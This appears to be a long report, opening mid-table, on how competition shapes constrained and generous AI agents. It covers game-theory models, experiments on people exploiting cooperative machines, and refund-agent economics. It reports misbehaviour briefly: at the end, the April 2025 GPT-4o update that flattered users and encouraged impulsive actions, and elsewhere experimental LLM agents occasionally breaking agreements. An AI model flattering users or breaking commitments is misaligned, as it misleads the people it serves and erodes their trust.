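| Selfish person, unconstrained AI | 5 from the 28% who adopted, 1 from the rest | 2.12 |

Conditional cooperators earn an average of 1.31 across the two AIs. They don't regret adopting the constrained AI, because they value both choices at 2.4. Selfish people don't adopt it, because they would earn only 1.20.

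### Why adoption falls to zero

At a 40% share, both types earn more than the 1 they would get without the constrained AI, but selfish people gain more, so their share grows.

| Share of conditional cooperators | Adopters among them | Their average payoff | Selfish people's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 1.31 | 2.12 |
| 30% | 53% | 1.10 | 1.64 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| 16.7% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

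As conditional cooperators become rarer, an adopter meets more people who defect, and fewer people find the constrained AI worthwhile. When conditional cooperators make up 20% of the population, an adopter earns only 0.6 but still values the outcome at 1.2, so they keep using an AI that loses money. When the share falls to 1/6, adoption is zero and everyone defects again. The types then earn the same, so selection stops.

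Everyone ends up with a payoff of 1, as they would have without the constrained AI, but there are fewer than half as many conditional cooperators. Without the AI, their share would have stayed at 40%, because their preferences would never have affected what they did.

The selfish advantage does not depend on these particular payoffs. A selfish person can copy a conditional cooperator's choice of AI and then defect whenever that AI permits it. Defecting always earns more than cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so selfish people never earn less than conditional cooperators in equilibrium. Ao and Wu also use this argument in each of their variations.

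Ao and Wu contrast their result with Dan Hendrycks's 2023 argument that competition may weed out constrained AIs because an unconstrained AI can behave well when that is useful and keep its other options. In their model, the constraint makes the AI worth having, but demand for it disappears because its success changes the population of users.

### A constraint that is hard to see, or sometimes fails

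Suppose each side sees the other's AI only with probability p. An adopter then wins over a conditional cooperator only when the constraint is visible, so the first adopter's expected value is 6px, and adoption begins at 1/(6p). If people see the choice half the time, the cutoff is 1/3. (With these payoffs the formula applies when p is above 1/3.)

Poor visibility makes the constrained AI less useful, so it does less damage to the people who use it. A population that starts with 40% conditional cooperators ends with 33% when p is one half, and 17% when p is 1. A population that starts at 25% stays there when p is one half, because nobody adopts the AI. In the earlier models, conditional cooperators did better when others could see their preferences, because they could still defect on a selfish opponent. Here the AI cannot defect, so a selfish opponent who sees its commitment can exploit it.

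A constraint that sometimes fails has the opposite effect. Suppose the constrained AI leaves its user free to defect 10% of the time, and the other side knows this rate but can't tell when it happens. Conditional cooperators still cooperate with it, since a 90% chance of cooperation is well above the 50% they need. The adopter keeps the benefit of the commitment and occasionally gets to defect, which yields 5 against a cooperator or 1 against a selfish person. Adoption is then worth 5.8x + 0.1, and it begins when the share of conditional cooperators is about 0.155 instead of 0.167. Selection against them continues until their share falls to the lower figure. An AI company that left a small loophole in its constraint would make the product slightly more attractive and the final population slightly more selfish.

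### The right to refuse

In Ao and Wu's third variation, either side can walk away after seeing the other's AI. If either does, both receive a fixed payoff and neither looks for another partner. Let this payoff be 0.5.

Refusal to deal can remove the selfish advantage completely. In one equilibrium, everyone, including selfish people, uses the constrained AI and refuses to deal with anyone who doesn't. They all earn 3, while a selfish person who switched to the unconstrained AI would find no partners and earn 0.5. Because selfish people and conditional cooperators earn the same, selection doesn't change the share of conditional cooperators.

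However, this works only if people expect one another to refuse, and the original equilibrium also remains possible whenever conditional cooperators make up more than 1/6 of the population. In that equilibrium, an adopter who meets an unconstrained user has a one-in-six chance of facing a conditional cooperator, and values the resulting cooperation at 6. Accepting is therefore worth 1 on average, compared with 0.5 for refusing, so the adopter accepts and selfish people continue to exploit adopters.

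Conditional cooperators can also fall behind by refusing to deal with unconstrained users, at population shares where nobody would otherwise adopt the constrained AI. Suppose conditional cooperators are 10% of the population, and all of them adopt it and refuse unconstrained users, who then deal only with each other. Conditional cooperators earn 3 in a tenth of their meetings and the outside payoff of 0.5 in the rest, for an average of 0.75. Selfish people average 0.95. Conditional cooperators earn less because they turn down too many deals, not because anyone exploits them. With this outside payoff, equilibria of this kind exist when their share is between 1/12 and 1/6.

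Raising the payoff from walking away does not solve the problem. If that payoff is 1.5, there is an equilibrium at a 40% share in which unconstrained users refuse each other but accept adopters. Selfish people then average 2.2 and conditional cooperators 1.5. Ao and Wu leave open which equilibrium people would reach. A trading platform might determine this by admitting only constrained agents, since unconstrained users would then be refused automatically.

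For refusal to support cooperation, commitments must also be binding. Song and Han (2025), in *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied promises that players could break. Two players first decided whether to give up a small part of their payoff to join a commitment, and then cooperated, defected or left. The option to leave made players somewhat more willing to commit, but cooperation fell almost to zero and most players left.

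Song and Han then added rewards for keeping the commitment. A reward of about three-quarters of the payoff from mutual cooperation was enough to make cooperation widespread. But when everyone who had committed and did not defect was eligible, some players committed, left at once and collected the reward. Rewarding only players who cooperated prevented this, though the looser rule still produced higher total payoffs when the payoff for leaving was high and the budget for rewards was small.

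An institution can also try to keep selfish people out. In *Institutional Screening and the Sustainability of Conditional Cooperation* (2023), Holdahl and Wu show that an entry fee can separate conditional cooperators from everyone else, because conditional cooperators value a cooperative group more. With the payoffs used here, though, a selfish person gains 4 by entering a group of cooperators and defecting, so the fee would have to be above 4, which is more than the 2 a conditional cooperator gains by joining. A deposit that defectors forfeit would be cheaper, since losing anything over 2 makes defecting on a cooperator unprofitable.

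### Unconditional and conditional generosity

Ao and Wu's constrained AI cooperates with everyone, even when it can see that the other side is free to exploit it. *Emergence of cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's dilemma* (Zimmaro, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) compares "Samaritan" AIs, which likewise help everyone, with "Discriminatory" AIs, which help only those who cooperate. These AIs are players themselves and do not represent anybody.

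The preprint *Discriminatory or Samaritan* (Booker, Miranda and colleagues, 2023) describes a population of 100 people joined by a fixed number of AIs, in which everyone meets at random. A cooperator gives up 1 unit of payoff so that the other player gains 2. From time to time a person looks at another player, human or AI, and may copy what that player does. The intensity of selection, β, measures how much payoffs affect this decision. When β is near zero, people copy almost at random, and when it is high, they nearly always copy whoever has the higher payoff.

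A Samaritan AI gives everyone a payoff of 2, but cooperators give up 1 in return, so defectors end up with more. It can therefore encourage cooperation only by setting an example for people to copy. A Discriminatory AI makes cooperation more profitable than defection, since it leaves cooperators with 1 and defectors with nothing. However, it sets no example, because it treats each person as that person treats it.

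The formulas in the preprint give the number of AIs needed before the 100 people spend more time cooperating than defecting.

| Intensity of selection | Samaritan AIs needed | Discriminatory AIs needed |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.1 | 3 | 102 |
| β = 1 | 58 | 102 |
| β = 5 | more than 5,000 | 102 |

A handful of unconditionally generous AIs is enough to get people to cooperate when people pay little attention to earnings, but nearly useless when they copy whatever earns the most. Markets are probably closer to the second case, since companies watch their rivals' profits. Zimmaro and colleagues also found that when people can tell AIs from humans, they cooperate more if they ignore how well the AIs are doing. An unconditionally generous AI among defectors earns less than they do, so people who compare earnings have little reason to copy it.

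Si, He and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative bots exhibit nuanced effects on cooperation across strategic frameworks*, found the same dependence on imitation in a population of 500. Bots that cooperated 90% of the time raised human cooperation when imitation was weak, but defection persisted when imitation was strong. On a grid where people interacted only with their eight neighbours, the bots reduced cooperation in two of three versions of the model. Cooperators on a grid normally survive by clustering together, and the bots probably gave nearby defectors someone to exploit.

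Booker and colleagues assume in their main results that a Discriminatory AI always recognises a cooperator. If it is right with probability a, a cooperator gets 2a − 1 from it on average and a defector gets 2(1 − a). The cooperator's advantage is 4a − 3, which is 1 with perfect recognition and 0.6 at 90% accuracy. Below 75% accuracy, defectors get more from the AI than cooperators do.

Losses cannot drive either type of AI out of use in these models. A Samaritan loses 1 every time it meets a defector, and in a market its deployer would bear that loss. The results therefore concern how generous AIs affect people but do not show that competition would keep such AIs in use.

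### Generous hosts and strict gatekeepers

In the Prisoner's Dilemma both sides have the same options, but a company and its customer usually don't. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues, 2026) gives the two sides different roles. Proposers offer a receiver either half of a sum of money or a tenth of it. Receivers either accept any offer or insist on half, and if they refuse, both sides get nothing. Each role has 100 people, who copy successful people or AIs in the same role.

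Song and colleagues added three kinds of AI. Samaritan proposers always offer half. Strict receivers always insist on half. Discriminatory proposers predict what each receiver will accept, and offer half only to those who insist on it.

When people copied high earners very closely (β = 100), Samaritan proposers failed completely. They offer strict and undemanding receivers the same amount, so they give people no reason to become strict. A human proposer who offers undemanding receivers a tenth keeps 0.9 instead of 0.5. Song and colleagues report that, in the same conditions, 58 strict receivers or about 8 Discriminatory proposers made both human populations fair.

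These two numbers may be too low. With 58 strict AIs and 100 people who accept anything, a low offer earns 0.57 on average and a fair one 0.50. Fair offers earn more only when there are more than 80 strict AIs, and insisting on half earns more only when there are more than 25 Discriminatory proposers. The order stays the same, however. AIs that reward strictness have the largest effect, followed by AIs that refuse unfair offers and then AIs that are simply generous.

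In a wider comparison that varied the offers, the number of AIs and β, the population became almost completely fair in about 88% of settings with Samaritan AIs and 50% of settings with Discriminatory ones. Samaritan AIs therefore seem to do better, but the percentages aren't directly comparable because the Samaritan settings could include strict receivers as well as generous proposers, while the Discriminatory settings had only proposers.

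A strict receiver is a guarded agent, because it gives up a tenth of the money each time it rejects an unfair offer. It can still make the people around it fairer when they closely copy high earners, which a generous proposer cannot do. Generous proposers do help when people copy almost at random. At β = 0.1, a single Samaritan proposer made the human proposers fair, though only some of the receivers came to insist on half.

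### What the result depends on

The decline in Ao and Wu's model depends most on the constrained AI's inability to respond to defection. The AI choices are visible before anyone acts, so the constrained AI has the information it needs to protect its user, but its constraint prevents it from using that information.

An AI that cooperated only with copies of itself, as the programs that read each other's code do, would not have this weakness. Selfish people could no longer exploit its users, so they would have reason to adopt it too. Once everyone used it, both types would earn 3 and selection would no longer favour selfish people.

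Ao and Wu's players also meet only once, but repeated play would not protect an AI that still had to cooperate every time. Over ten rounds, a selfish opponent would score 50 and the AI would score 0. Repetition helps an agent that can respond to its opponent's moves, such as tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. If 40% of the population plays tit-for-tat for ten rounds and the rest always defect, tit-for-tat averages 17.4 and the defectors 11.6. Tit-for-tat stays ahead as long as it makes up more than one-seventeenth of the population.

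Reputation could protect even an AI that cannot retaliate, provided that others retaliate on its behalf. A selfish user gains 2 by defecting on a constrained AI instead of cooperating with it. If a public record of the defection reduces the user's payoffs from later business by more than 2, the user does better by cooperating. Kleiman-Weiner et al. (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, built an agent that values another player's payoff only to the extent that it believes that player cooperates in the same way. It forms this belief from its own dealings and from watching others. The agent sustained cooperation when games were repeated, and when players met only once but others could watch. In evolutionary competition, it beat the existing fixed strategies.

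Ao and Wu also assume that delegating to an AI does not change how a person wants to behave. The evidence is mixed. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes experiments in which people bargained more fairly through an agent they had programmed. Ao and Wu cite a 2025 study by Nils Köbis and colleagues, in which people asked for more dishonesty when they could give a machine a general goal instead of exact instructions.

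How soon any decline would matter depends on whether the "types" are people or companies. The shares of people with different lasting values may take decades to change, far longer than any AI product stays on sale. The shares of companies with different policies towards their trading partners could change in only a few years, because companies copy profitable rivals and unprofitable companies close.

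For a company, the terms of the commitment matter more than whether it makes one. A retailer whose agent must pay every refund claim is in the position of Ao and Wu's adopters, and a shopper who makes ten false claims of $40 collects $400. If the agent follows the policy suggested earlier and trusts each customer until it catches a false claim, honest shoppers get nearly the same promise. A cheat who is caught after the agent pays his first claim collects only $40, unless he can open a new account.

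## How people treat cooperative machines in experiments

How much a generous agent loses depends on how often people exploit it. Most of the evidence comes from economic games. These studies measure the exploitation rate, which is the share of people who take advantage of a cooperative machine, and the "machine penalty", which is how much less people cooperate with machines than with other people. A retailer considering replacing its clerks with an AI agent needs to know the penalty, while one that has already automated its refunds and is choosing between a generous agent and a guarded one needs to know the exploitation rate.

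### The first experiments

*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine online experiments with nearly 2,000 participants. Each person played one game once and knew whether the other player was a human or an AI. The AI cooperated as often as human players had in the same role.

In their Trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points for each side or let the second player decide. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and a split that gives the second player 100 and the first player nothing. A point was worth two cents, so the second player could gain an extra 60 cents by betraying the first player's trust.

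Among second players whose partner had trusted them, 75% cooperated when the partner was a human and only 34% when it was an AI. 83% had predicted that the AI would cooperate and 79% that a human would, so they had not expected the AI to be more selfish.

| Game | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game, second player | 75% | 34% |
| Reciprocity game, last move | 43% | 22% |
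| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% |

Chicken resembles the Prisoner's Dilemma, except that a player who expects the other side to defect does better by cooperating. In the Reciprocity game, the other side has already taken a risk to help the participant, with nothing extra to gain. The participant can then split the money, at $1 each, or take all $2. Participants who kept it all felt much less guilty if their partner was an AI.

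The small gap in the Stag Hunt could easily be chance. In that game, a player who defects on a cooperator earns more than the other player but less than they would have earned by cooperating. If people mainly wanted to beat the machine, they would have defected more against it here too. Karpus and colleagues concluded that people exploit AI for the money.

At these rates, a guarded AI would earn more in this game than a generous one. An AI in the first player's role that always trusted people would earn 70 points from about a third of them and nothing from the rest, an average of 24, which is less than the 30 it would get from the safe option. A human in the same role would average about 53 by trusting. The safe option is better whenever fewer than 43% of people return the trust.

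### Japan and the United States

*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) repeated the Trust game and the Prisoner's Dilemma with 600 people in Japan, using the same instructions and similar stakes. It compared the Japanese participants with the earlier American ones.

When trusted, Japanese second players cooperated with 56% of AIs and 66% of humans. An AI that always trusted would therefore have averaged 39 points in Japan, more than it would have earned by not trusting. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Japanese participants cooperated with AIs and humans at almost the same rate, about 41%.

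The Japanese data do not rule out a machine penalty. Across the two games, the study had only a 23% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one it observed. There is stronger evidence that the gap in the Trust game is smaller in Japan than in the United States.

Guilt may be part of the reason. On a scale from 0 to 6, Americans who exploited a partner reported an average guilt of 1.5 if the partner was human and 0.7 if it was an AI. Japanese participants reported 2.5 after exploiting an AI and a similar level after exploiting a human. This is only a correlation. The researchers also suggest that Japanese participants may worry more about their reputation or think more about a person who might benefit from the AI's earnings. Both sets of data predate ChatGPT, so attitudes may have changed since.

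### Who loses the money

In these versions of the games, no person received what the AI earned. A refund agent's deployer bears its losses, so people may treat the agent better than these experiments suggest.

Von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, examined the instructions of 160 earlier experiments and found that 132 did not tell participants what happened to the machine's earnings. They then ran an experiment with 1,198 Americans, 899 of whom each made 30 choices between a more selfish and a less selfish division of money.

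| Who received the other side's money | Less selfish choices |
|---|---|
| A human partner | 30% |
| Another participant, through a machine | 24% |
| The machine's programmer | 24% |
| The machine itself | 13% |
| Nobody | 9% |
| Participants were not told | 14% |

People were nearly as generous to a person behind a machine as to a human partner. When they had no information about who would benefit, they behaved as if no person would, and von Schenk and colleagues concluded that people form beliefs about this in a self-serving way. A customer who makes a false claim without thinking about who pays for it could likewise find it convenient to assume that no person does.

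A company may also get less sympathy than an individual. In a later round of their 2021 experiments, Karpus and colleagues told some participants that the AI earned money for an institution, and people still exploited it in the Trust game. A large retailer is probably closer to this case.

### Language models that act for someone else

In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) had an early version of ChatGPT make decisions for real people, who received the resulting payoffs. The main experiment had 2,905 participants, mostly similar to the British population in age, gender and education.

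People cooperated in 49% of Prisoner's Dilemmas when ChatGPT chose for their partner and 56% when the partner chose. In the trust game, the first player could send 2 units, which the experimenters tripled to 6. People trusted ChatGPT 62% of the time and humans 74%. Second players returned 2.35 units on average if ChatGPT had decided to send the money and 2.55 if a human had, so sending it was still slightly profitable, unlike in the American Trust game.

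The gaps are much smaller than in the first experiments, and the human beneficiary may explain some of the difference. But the games also had different payoffs, and participants in these treatments made their decisions about a human and an AI side by side, which may have led some to treat the two alike.

Another group did not know whether ChatGPT or their partner had made the decision. They behaved as if they were dealing with a human, although they expected many partners to delegate. Participants also delegated slightly more of their own decisions when nobody would find out (41% compared with 38%). A company could therefore be tempted to hide that its agent is an AI.

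### When the machine can talk or retaliate

Hiding the label may not help an agent that always cooperates. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, recruited 1,152 Chinese students to play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with a new partner in each round. The two sides exchanged messages before choosing. The AI partners used GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, with one of three sets of instructions:

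- "cooperative" agents tried to help the other side and almost always cooperated;
- "selfish" agents tried to maximise their own payoff;
- "fair" agents balanced the two sides' interests, with slightly more weight on their own.

Students cooperated with the fair agents about as often as with other students, but significantly less often with the other two kinds. The main results held when students did not know whether their partners were human. This suggests that people were responding to how the cooperative agents behaved as well as to the fact that they were machines.

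Students often agreed in their messages to cooperate and then defected. They broke these agreements more often with every kind of AI than with another student. They broke fewer agreements with the fair agents than with the cooperative ones, which never broke their own.

Fair agents occasionally broke agreements, mostly to avoid a risk or an unequal outcome. Wang and colleagues found that people cooperated most with agents that occasionally did this, but the agents also differed in what they wrote and how they reasoned. The result fits the earlier models in which agents that cooperate conditionally do better than those that always cooperate, but it does not show that a company would gain by having its agent break promises.

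*Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) found that the machine penalty can disappear or even reverse. Its 234 participants played repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, mostly against GPT-5.2, with an 80% chance that the game would continue after each round. They cooperated in 49% of rounds when they could not communicate with the AI, and in 84% when they could chat with it once before the game. Chatting before every round made almost no further difference.

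When they could chat before every round, participants paired with the AI cooperated about eight percentage points more than those paired with a human. This gap was no longer statistically clear in the last three of the seven games. The comparison was also imperfect because the two groups took part at different universities, and the chat lasted up to 120 seconds with the AI and 40 with a human. No group of people played each other without chat, so the 49% cannot be compared with a human baseline to test whether a penalty existed before communication.

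GPT-5.2 usually began by cooperating and retaliated against defection, so people stood to earn less by exploiting it. A person could expect 150 points per game (£12) if both players always cooperated, but only 105 (£8.40) by always defecting against a partner that copied their last move. In the Trust game and the Reciprocity game, the machine has no chance to retaliate.

*Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation* shows how easily experiments can confuse the effect of a machine's identity with the effect of communication. People cooperated much less with a silent robot than with one another, but they could speak to the robot and not to a human partner, and the robot also used a different strategy. The researchers therefore ran another experiment to separate these causes.

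### Groups

An AI label made no detectable difference when people could not single out the machine. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026), groups of three people and one simple bot played ten rounds of a public goods game, in which members decide how much to contribute to a shared fund. Each player had 100 tokens per round. The experimenters multiplied the fund by 1.5 and divided it equally, so each member received 37.5 tokens for every 100 that a player contributed.

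Half the groups thought the bot was a human. Among the 236 people in the final sample, the label changed the average contribution by less than five tokens. However, participants saw only the group's total, so they could not tell what the bot had contributed or withhold money from it alone. The stakes were also tiny, since contributing all 100 tokens cost a player about four pence.

In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), people could treat each partner differently. Groups of three divided 12 points, and any two members could reach a deal without the third. Every player was human, but the software presented some of them to the others as AI. The analysis covered 2,234 people.

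In groups with both labels, players labelled "AI" earned £0.73 per round and those labelled "human" earned £0.88, a difference of about 18%. "AI" players were left out of deals slightly more often, but most of the gap came from worse terms in the deals they joined. When "human" players faced one opponent with each label, their first offers gave the "human" opponent an average of 3.3 points and the "AI" opponent 2.4.

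Some participants read that the AI represented a human, but this did little to reduce the gap, though Godazgar and colleagues could not rule out a modest effect. Their result seems to conflict with that of von Schenk and colleagues, who found that people were much more generous when a human benefited. One possible reason is that bargainers offer an AI less because they expect it to accept less, whoever gets the money.

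A refund claim is closer to this bargaining game than to the public goods game, because a customer deals with one identifiable agent.

### Do people learn to exploit machines?

These experiments show little sign that exploitation becomes more common as people discover what a machine will tolerate. The earnings gap in the bargaining game hardly changed over ten rounds. In the games without chat against GPT-5.2, the share of rounds in which both sides cooperated rose from 34% in the first three games to 52% in the last three. People may have learned that exploiting this partner did not raise their earnings.

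An agent that never retaliates should be a harder test. In *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, people cooperated more with a partner that always cooperated than with one that chose at random, and the difference grew over time. But cooperation with the random partner was falling, so the growing difference does not rule out that people sometimes exploited the cooperative one.

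None of these experiments lets participants tell one another what works, but a customer who finds a story that a refund agent accepts can share it, and it may reach thousands of others.

### False claims outside the laboratory

There is less evidence from everyday life. Wang and colleagues cite reports that drivers are more likely to refuse the right of way to self-driving cars than to human drivers. This resembles exploitation because the driver relies on the car to brake, but it does not require lying to anyone.

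The share of American second players who betrayed an AI, 66%, is a poor estimate of the share of shoppers who would make a false refund claim. The experimenters gave every participant a chance to take the money without breaking any rule. A shopper has to think of a lie, and may lose an account or face prosecution if caught. But a false $40 claim is worth far more than the 60 cents at stake in the Trust game, and a few determined cheats can make many claims each.

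National figures for return fraud do not settle the question either, because they combine claims handled by people with claims handled by machines. A customer can now make a convincing picture of a torn coat with AI in seconds, which weakens the photograph requirement that the guarded retailer used at the start of the report. But the same picture may also fool a human clerk, so a rise in fake photographs would not show that people lie more readily to machines.

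Fraud estimates from companies that sell detection software need particular care, because a high figure helps sell the product and a flagged claim can be genuine. Suppose 300 of 10,000 claims include a fake photograph, and the software flags 80% of those claims and 2% of the others. It will flag 434 claims, which suggests a fraud rate of 4.3% when the true rate is 3%.

A retailer could measure the rate of false claims directly by randomly assigning claims to a clerk or an AI agent, telling customers which one they are dealing with before they describe the fault, and then inspecting the returned goods. It would need to inspect about 1,900 claims in each group to reliably tell a rate of 6% from one of 4%.

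## Customer goodwill and retention as payoffs

To judge whether a generous agent would be profitable, a retailer needs to know its rate of false claims and how much more its honest customers will spend if the agent treats them well. That extra spending is part of the agent's material payoff, so a design that loses money on today's claims can still spread if enough of the customers it helped come back.

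### How many exploiters a generous firm can afford

Suppose a customer says that a $40 item arrived broken. A guarded agent makes every such customer return the item, refunds the honest ones after an inspection, and recovers $10 from the parts. A generous agent refunds everyone at once and lets them keep the item. The generous agent costs the retailer $10 more than the guarded one when the customer is honest, and $40 more when the customer is an exploiter, whom the guarded agent would not have refunded.

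Let c be the cost of the concession to an honest customer, G the later profit it brings, L the loss to an exploiter, and e the exploiters' share of claims. The average gain per claim is

(1 − e)(G − c) − eL,

which is positive when

e < (G − c)/(G − c + L).

G equals the increase in the customer's chance of staying times the profit from a customer who stays. The table uses illustrative figures, with c = $10, L = $40 and a customer worth $300.

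| Rise in retention | G | Generosity pays if exploiters make fewer than |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | $9 | (never pays) |
| 4 points | $12 | 4.8% of claims |
| 6 points | $18 | 16.7% of claims |
| 10 points | $30 | 33.3% of claims |

When G is only a little above c, a small change in G changes the limit a lot, and retailers will find it hard to measure G precisely enough to estimate the limit well. To reliably tell a retention rate of 70% from one of 72%, a retailer would need to follow about 8,000 honest claimants in each group.

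The relevant figure is exploiters' share of claims, which can be much larger than their share of customers. If 2% of customers are exploiters who each make five claims a year, and the rest each make one claim every two years, exploiters make about 17% of claims.

The National Retail Federation's *2025 Retail Returns Landscape* (2025) estimates that 9% of returns in the United States are fraudulent, which falls between the limits for G = $12 and G = $18. The American Bankruptcy Institute reports that the federation's estimate for 2023 was 13.7%, but the federation changed its method that year. Both figures reflect retailers' existing checks, and a more generous agent would probably attract more exploiters.

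Better recognition of exploiters can raise the limit more than extra goodwill does. The history-checking agent described earlier paid 99% of honest claims and 9% of false ones. If it sends the remaining claims to inspection, generosity pays at G = $12 until exploiters make about 35% of claims. Retailers already have some of the tools for this. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, citing the federation's research, says 85% of retailers reported using AI or machine learning against return fraud.

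### Lenient return policies

Much of the evidence on later business comes from studies of return policies. Janakiraman, Syrdal and Freling (2016), in *The Effect of Return Policy Leniency on Consumer Purchase and Return Decisions*, combined the results of 21 papers. They distinguished five kinds of leniency:

- time, such as a longer deadline;
- money, such as a full refund instead of a partial one;
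- effort, such as less paperwork;
- scope, such as accepting returns of sale items;
- exchange, such as cash instead of store credit.

Overall, lenient return policies increased purchases more than they increased returns. Leniency about money and effort raised purchases, while leniency about scope raised returns. Leniency about time and exchange reduced returns.

This result is encouraging for an agent that doesn't ask for a photograph or a receipt, because such an agent is lenient about effort. But the threshold depends on how many customers stay and how many cheat, and neither purchases nor ordinary returns measure either number directly.

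A 2012 study by Amanda Bower and James Maxham comes closer to measuring retention. Its data, described in RetailWire's *Study Finds Wide Benefit to Free Online Returns*, include customers' spending at two online retailers over 49 months. After a free return, customers' purchases over the next two years rose by 58% at one retailer and 357% at the other. After a return they paid for, purchases fell by 74% and 100%.

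Taken at face value, even the smallest rise would add $174 to the value of a $300 customer, nearly ten times the G of $18 in the table. The true effect is probably much smaller. The data come from spending records rather than a randomised experiment, so customers who got free returns may have differed in other ways from those who paid for returns.

Lenient return policies can also encourage customers to try products they would otherwise hesitate to buy. *The Unexpected Benefits of Product Returns*, in strategy+business, reports that Andrew Petersen and V. Kumar found such policies could significantly increase long-term profits, partly for this reason.

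A retailer may anger customers if it becomes guarded again after being generous. The clothing company L.L.Bean ended its century-old lifetime return policy in 2018, and several customers sued. Inside Retail's *Retailers tough return policies spark customer backlash* describes later experiments in which people objected to stricter policies whether they returned products often or rarely, unless the retailer explained the change. A retailer that tries a generous agent for a few months should therefore probably tell customers from the start that it is a trial.

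### Concessions after something goes wrong

About 71% of consumers told the National Retail Federation that a poor experience makes them less likely to shop with a retailer again, according to Retail Insight Network. However, people don't always do what they say in surveys.

Halperin, Ho and colleagues (2019), in *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies*, measured actual spending in an experiment with 1.5 million Uber riders whose trips had taken longer than the app predicted. Their model of the company's decision is close to the one above. A company gains by apologising if

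π·[F(b₁) − F(b₀)] > κ,

where π is the profit from a customer who stays and κ is the cost of the apology. The customer believes with probability b₁ that the company is trustworthy if it apologises, and b₀ if it doesn't. F gives the chance that a customer with that belief stays. The left side is therefore G, and the condition is the same as G > c.

In the model, an apology changes the customer's belief only if it costs the company something, because untrustworthy companies would make free apologies just as often as trustworthy ones.

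Riders who had a late trip and got no apology spent 5–10% less than comparable riders. Other riders with late trips received an emailed apology, with or without a $5 coupon. The apology with a coupon raised later spending by more than the coupon cost, and the gain was still detectable after three months. An apology without a coupon had little effect and sometimes reduced spending. The same coupon raised spending less when it arrived at a random time, so part of its effect came from repairing the relationship.

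Uber's apologies worked best with less experienced users. Apologizing repeatedly after several late trips could do more harm than apologizing less often, apparently because customers took each apology as a promise to do better. An AI agent can write a gracious apology with almost no effort, so it may have even more trouble than Uber persuading customers with words.

Two differences limit what a retailer can conclude from this. Halperin and colleagues measured spending, but Uber keeps only part of each fare, so higher spending does not guarantee higher profit. Uber also knew from its own records which trips were late, so nobody could get a coupon by lying, and the experiment therefore tested concessions without exploiters. A refund agent has the same protection when the retailer's own data confirm the problem, as with a late parcel or a double charge. It can safely be more generous in those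 cases than with a coat that only the customer has seen.

Customers may also feel less goodwill towards an AI agent than towards a human clerk. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) cites a survey in which 70% of Americans found automated phone systems frustrating compared with live staff. In another survey, 81% of 594 consumers said they would rather wait a minute or more for a person than deal with an AI assistant immediately. These surveys recorded opinions and did not track whether the customers left.

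The ChatGPT experiment by Dvorak and colleagues gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. People returned about 8% less money when ChatGPT had decided to trust them than when a human had. If goodwill towards a refund agent were also 8% lower, the limit on exploiters would fall from 16.7% to 14.1% when G would otherwise be $18. When G would otherwise be $12, the limit would fall by almost half, from 4.8% to 2.5%, because most of the $12 covers the cost of the concession.

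### Who gets the customer's goodwill

A company that pays for a concession may not receive all the resulting goodwill. Marginal Revolution's *Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure* argues that AI models spread when they please consumers, because satisfied consumers buy the next generation and the maker earns more revenue. The argument is simplest when consumers pay the maker directly. But when a retailer's agent grants a refund, the retailer pays for it, and a customer who recognises the model may give its maker some of the credit.

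If a third of an $18 gain goes to the maker, the retailer's G is $12 and its limit falls from 16.7% to 4.8%. The maker could then profit from more generosity than its business customers would choose, at least until those customers switched to another model.

Branding reduces this problem. Insurance Business' *What the Munich Google ruling means for insurers* notes that most American insurance organisations use models built by someone else under their own brand, so a customer who receives a false statement sees the insurer's name. A satisfied customer also sees the insurer's name. The split is more likely when people shop through a well-known assistant and hardly notice which store handled the refund.

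Customers' own AI agents could reduce goodwill further. In October 2026, CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reported that major American banks were detecting personal agents they had not vetted operating in customers' accounts. An agent that picks the cheapest seller for each purchase does not take a store's past refunds into account. If half of honest customers shopped through such agents, the average G would fall from $18 to $9, below the $10 cost of the concession.

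An agent that feels no loyalty could still favour generous stores by keeping a record of refunds and adding the expected cost of a dispute to a product's price. If a $100 product has a 5% chance of being faulty and a store refuses half of genuine claims, buying there costs an extra $2.50 on average. The agent would then choose a store based on how the store is likely to treat the next claim, and a past concession would matter only as evidence of that. A store with a credible published policy could therefore win customers it had never helped.

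### Late gains and early approval

Even when the retailer gets all the goodwill, its losses come first. Suppose it handles 1,000 claims a month, of which 10% are false, and G is $18, spread evenly over two years. Each month's concessions cost $13,000 and eventually bring in $16,200, so the policy is profitable. But only $675 of that arrives in the first month. The retailer loses money every month until the twentieth, by which time it has lost almost $119,000, and it doesn't recover that until nearly five years after the policy starts.

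A company with small reserves might fail before customer goodwill pays off, and an impatient one would cancel the generous policy. Selection on short-term profits can therefore remove a generous agent that would have won over a longer period, much as selfish learning won in McAvoy and colleagues' model when learning rules changed quickly. Frequent updates make this worse, because customers pleased by one version may spend their money after another has replaced it, and the later version will then appear to have earned that revenue.

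Companies can avoid the wait by measuring customers' approval immediately, but approval is an unreliable substitute for later profit. OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o shows what can go wrong. The update made the model more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

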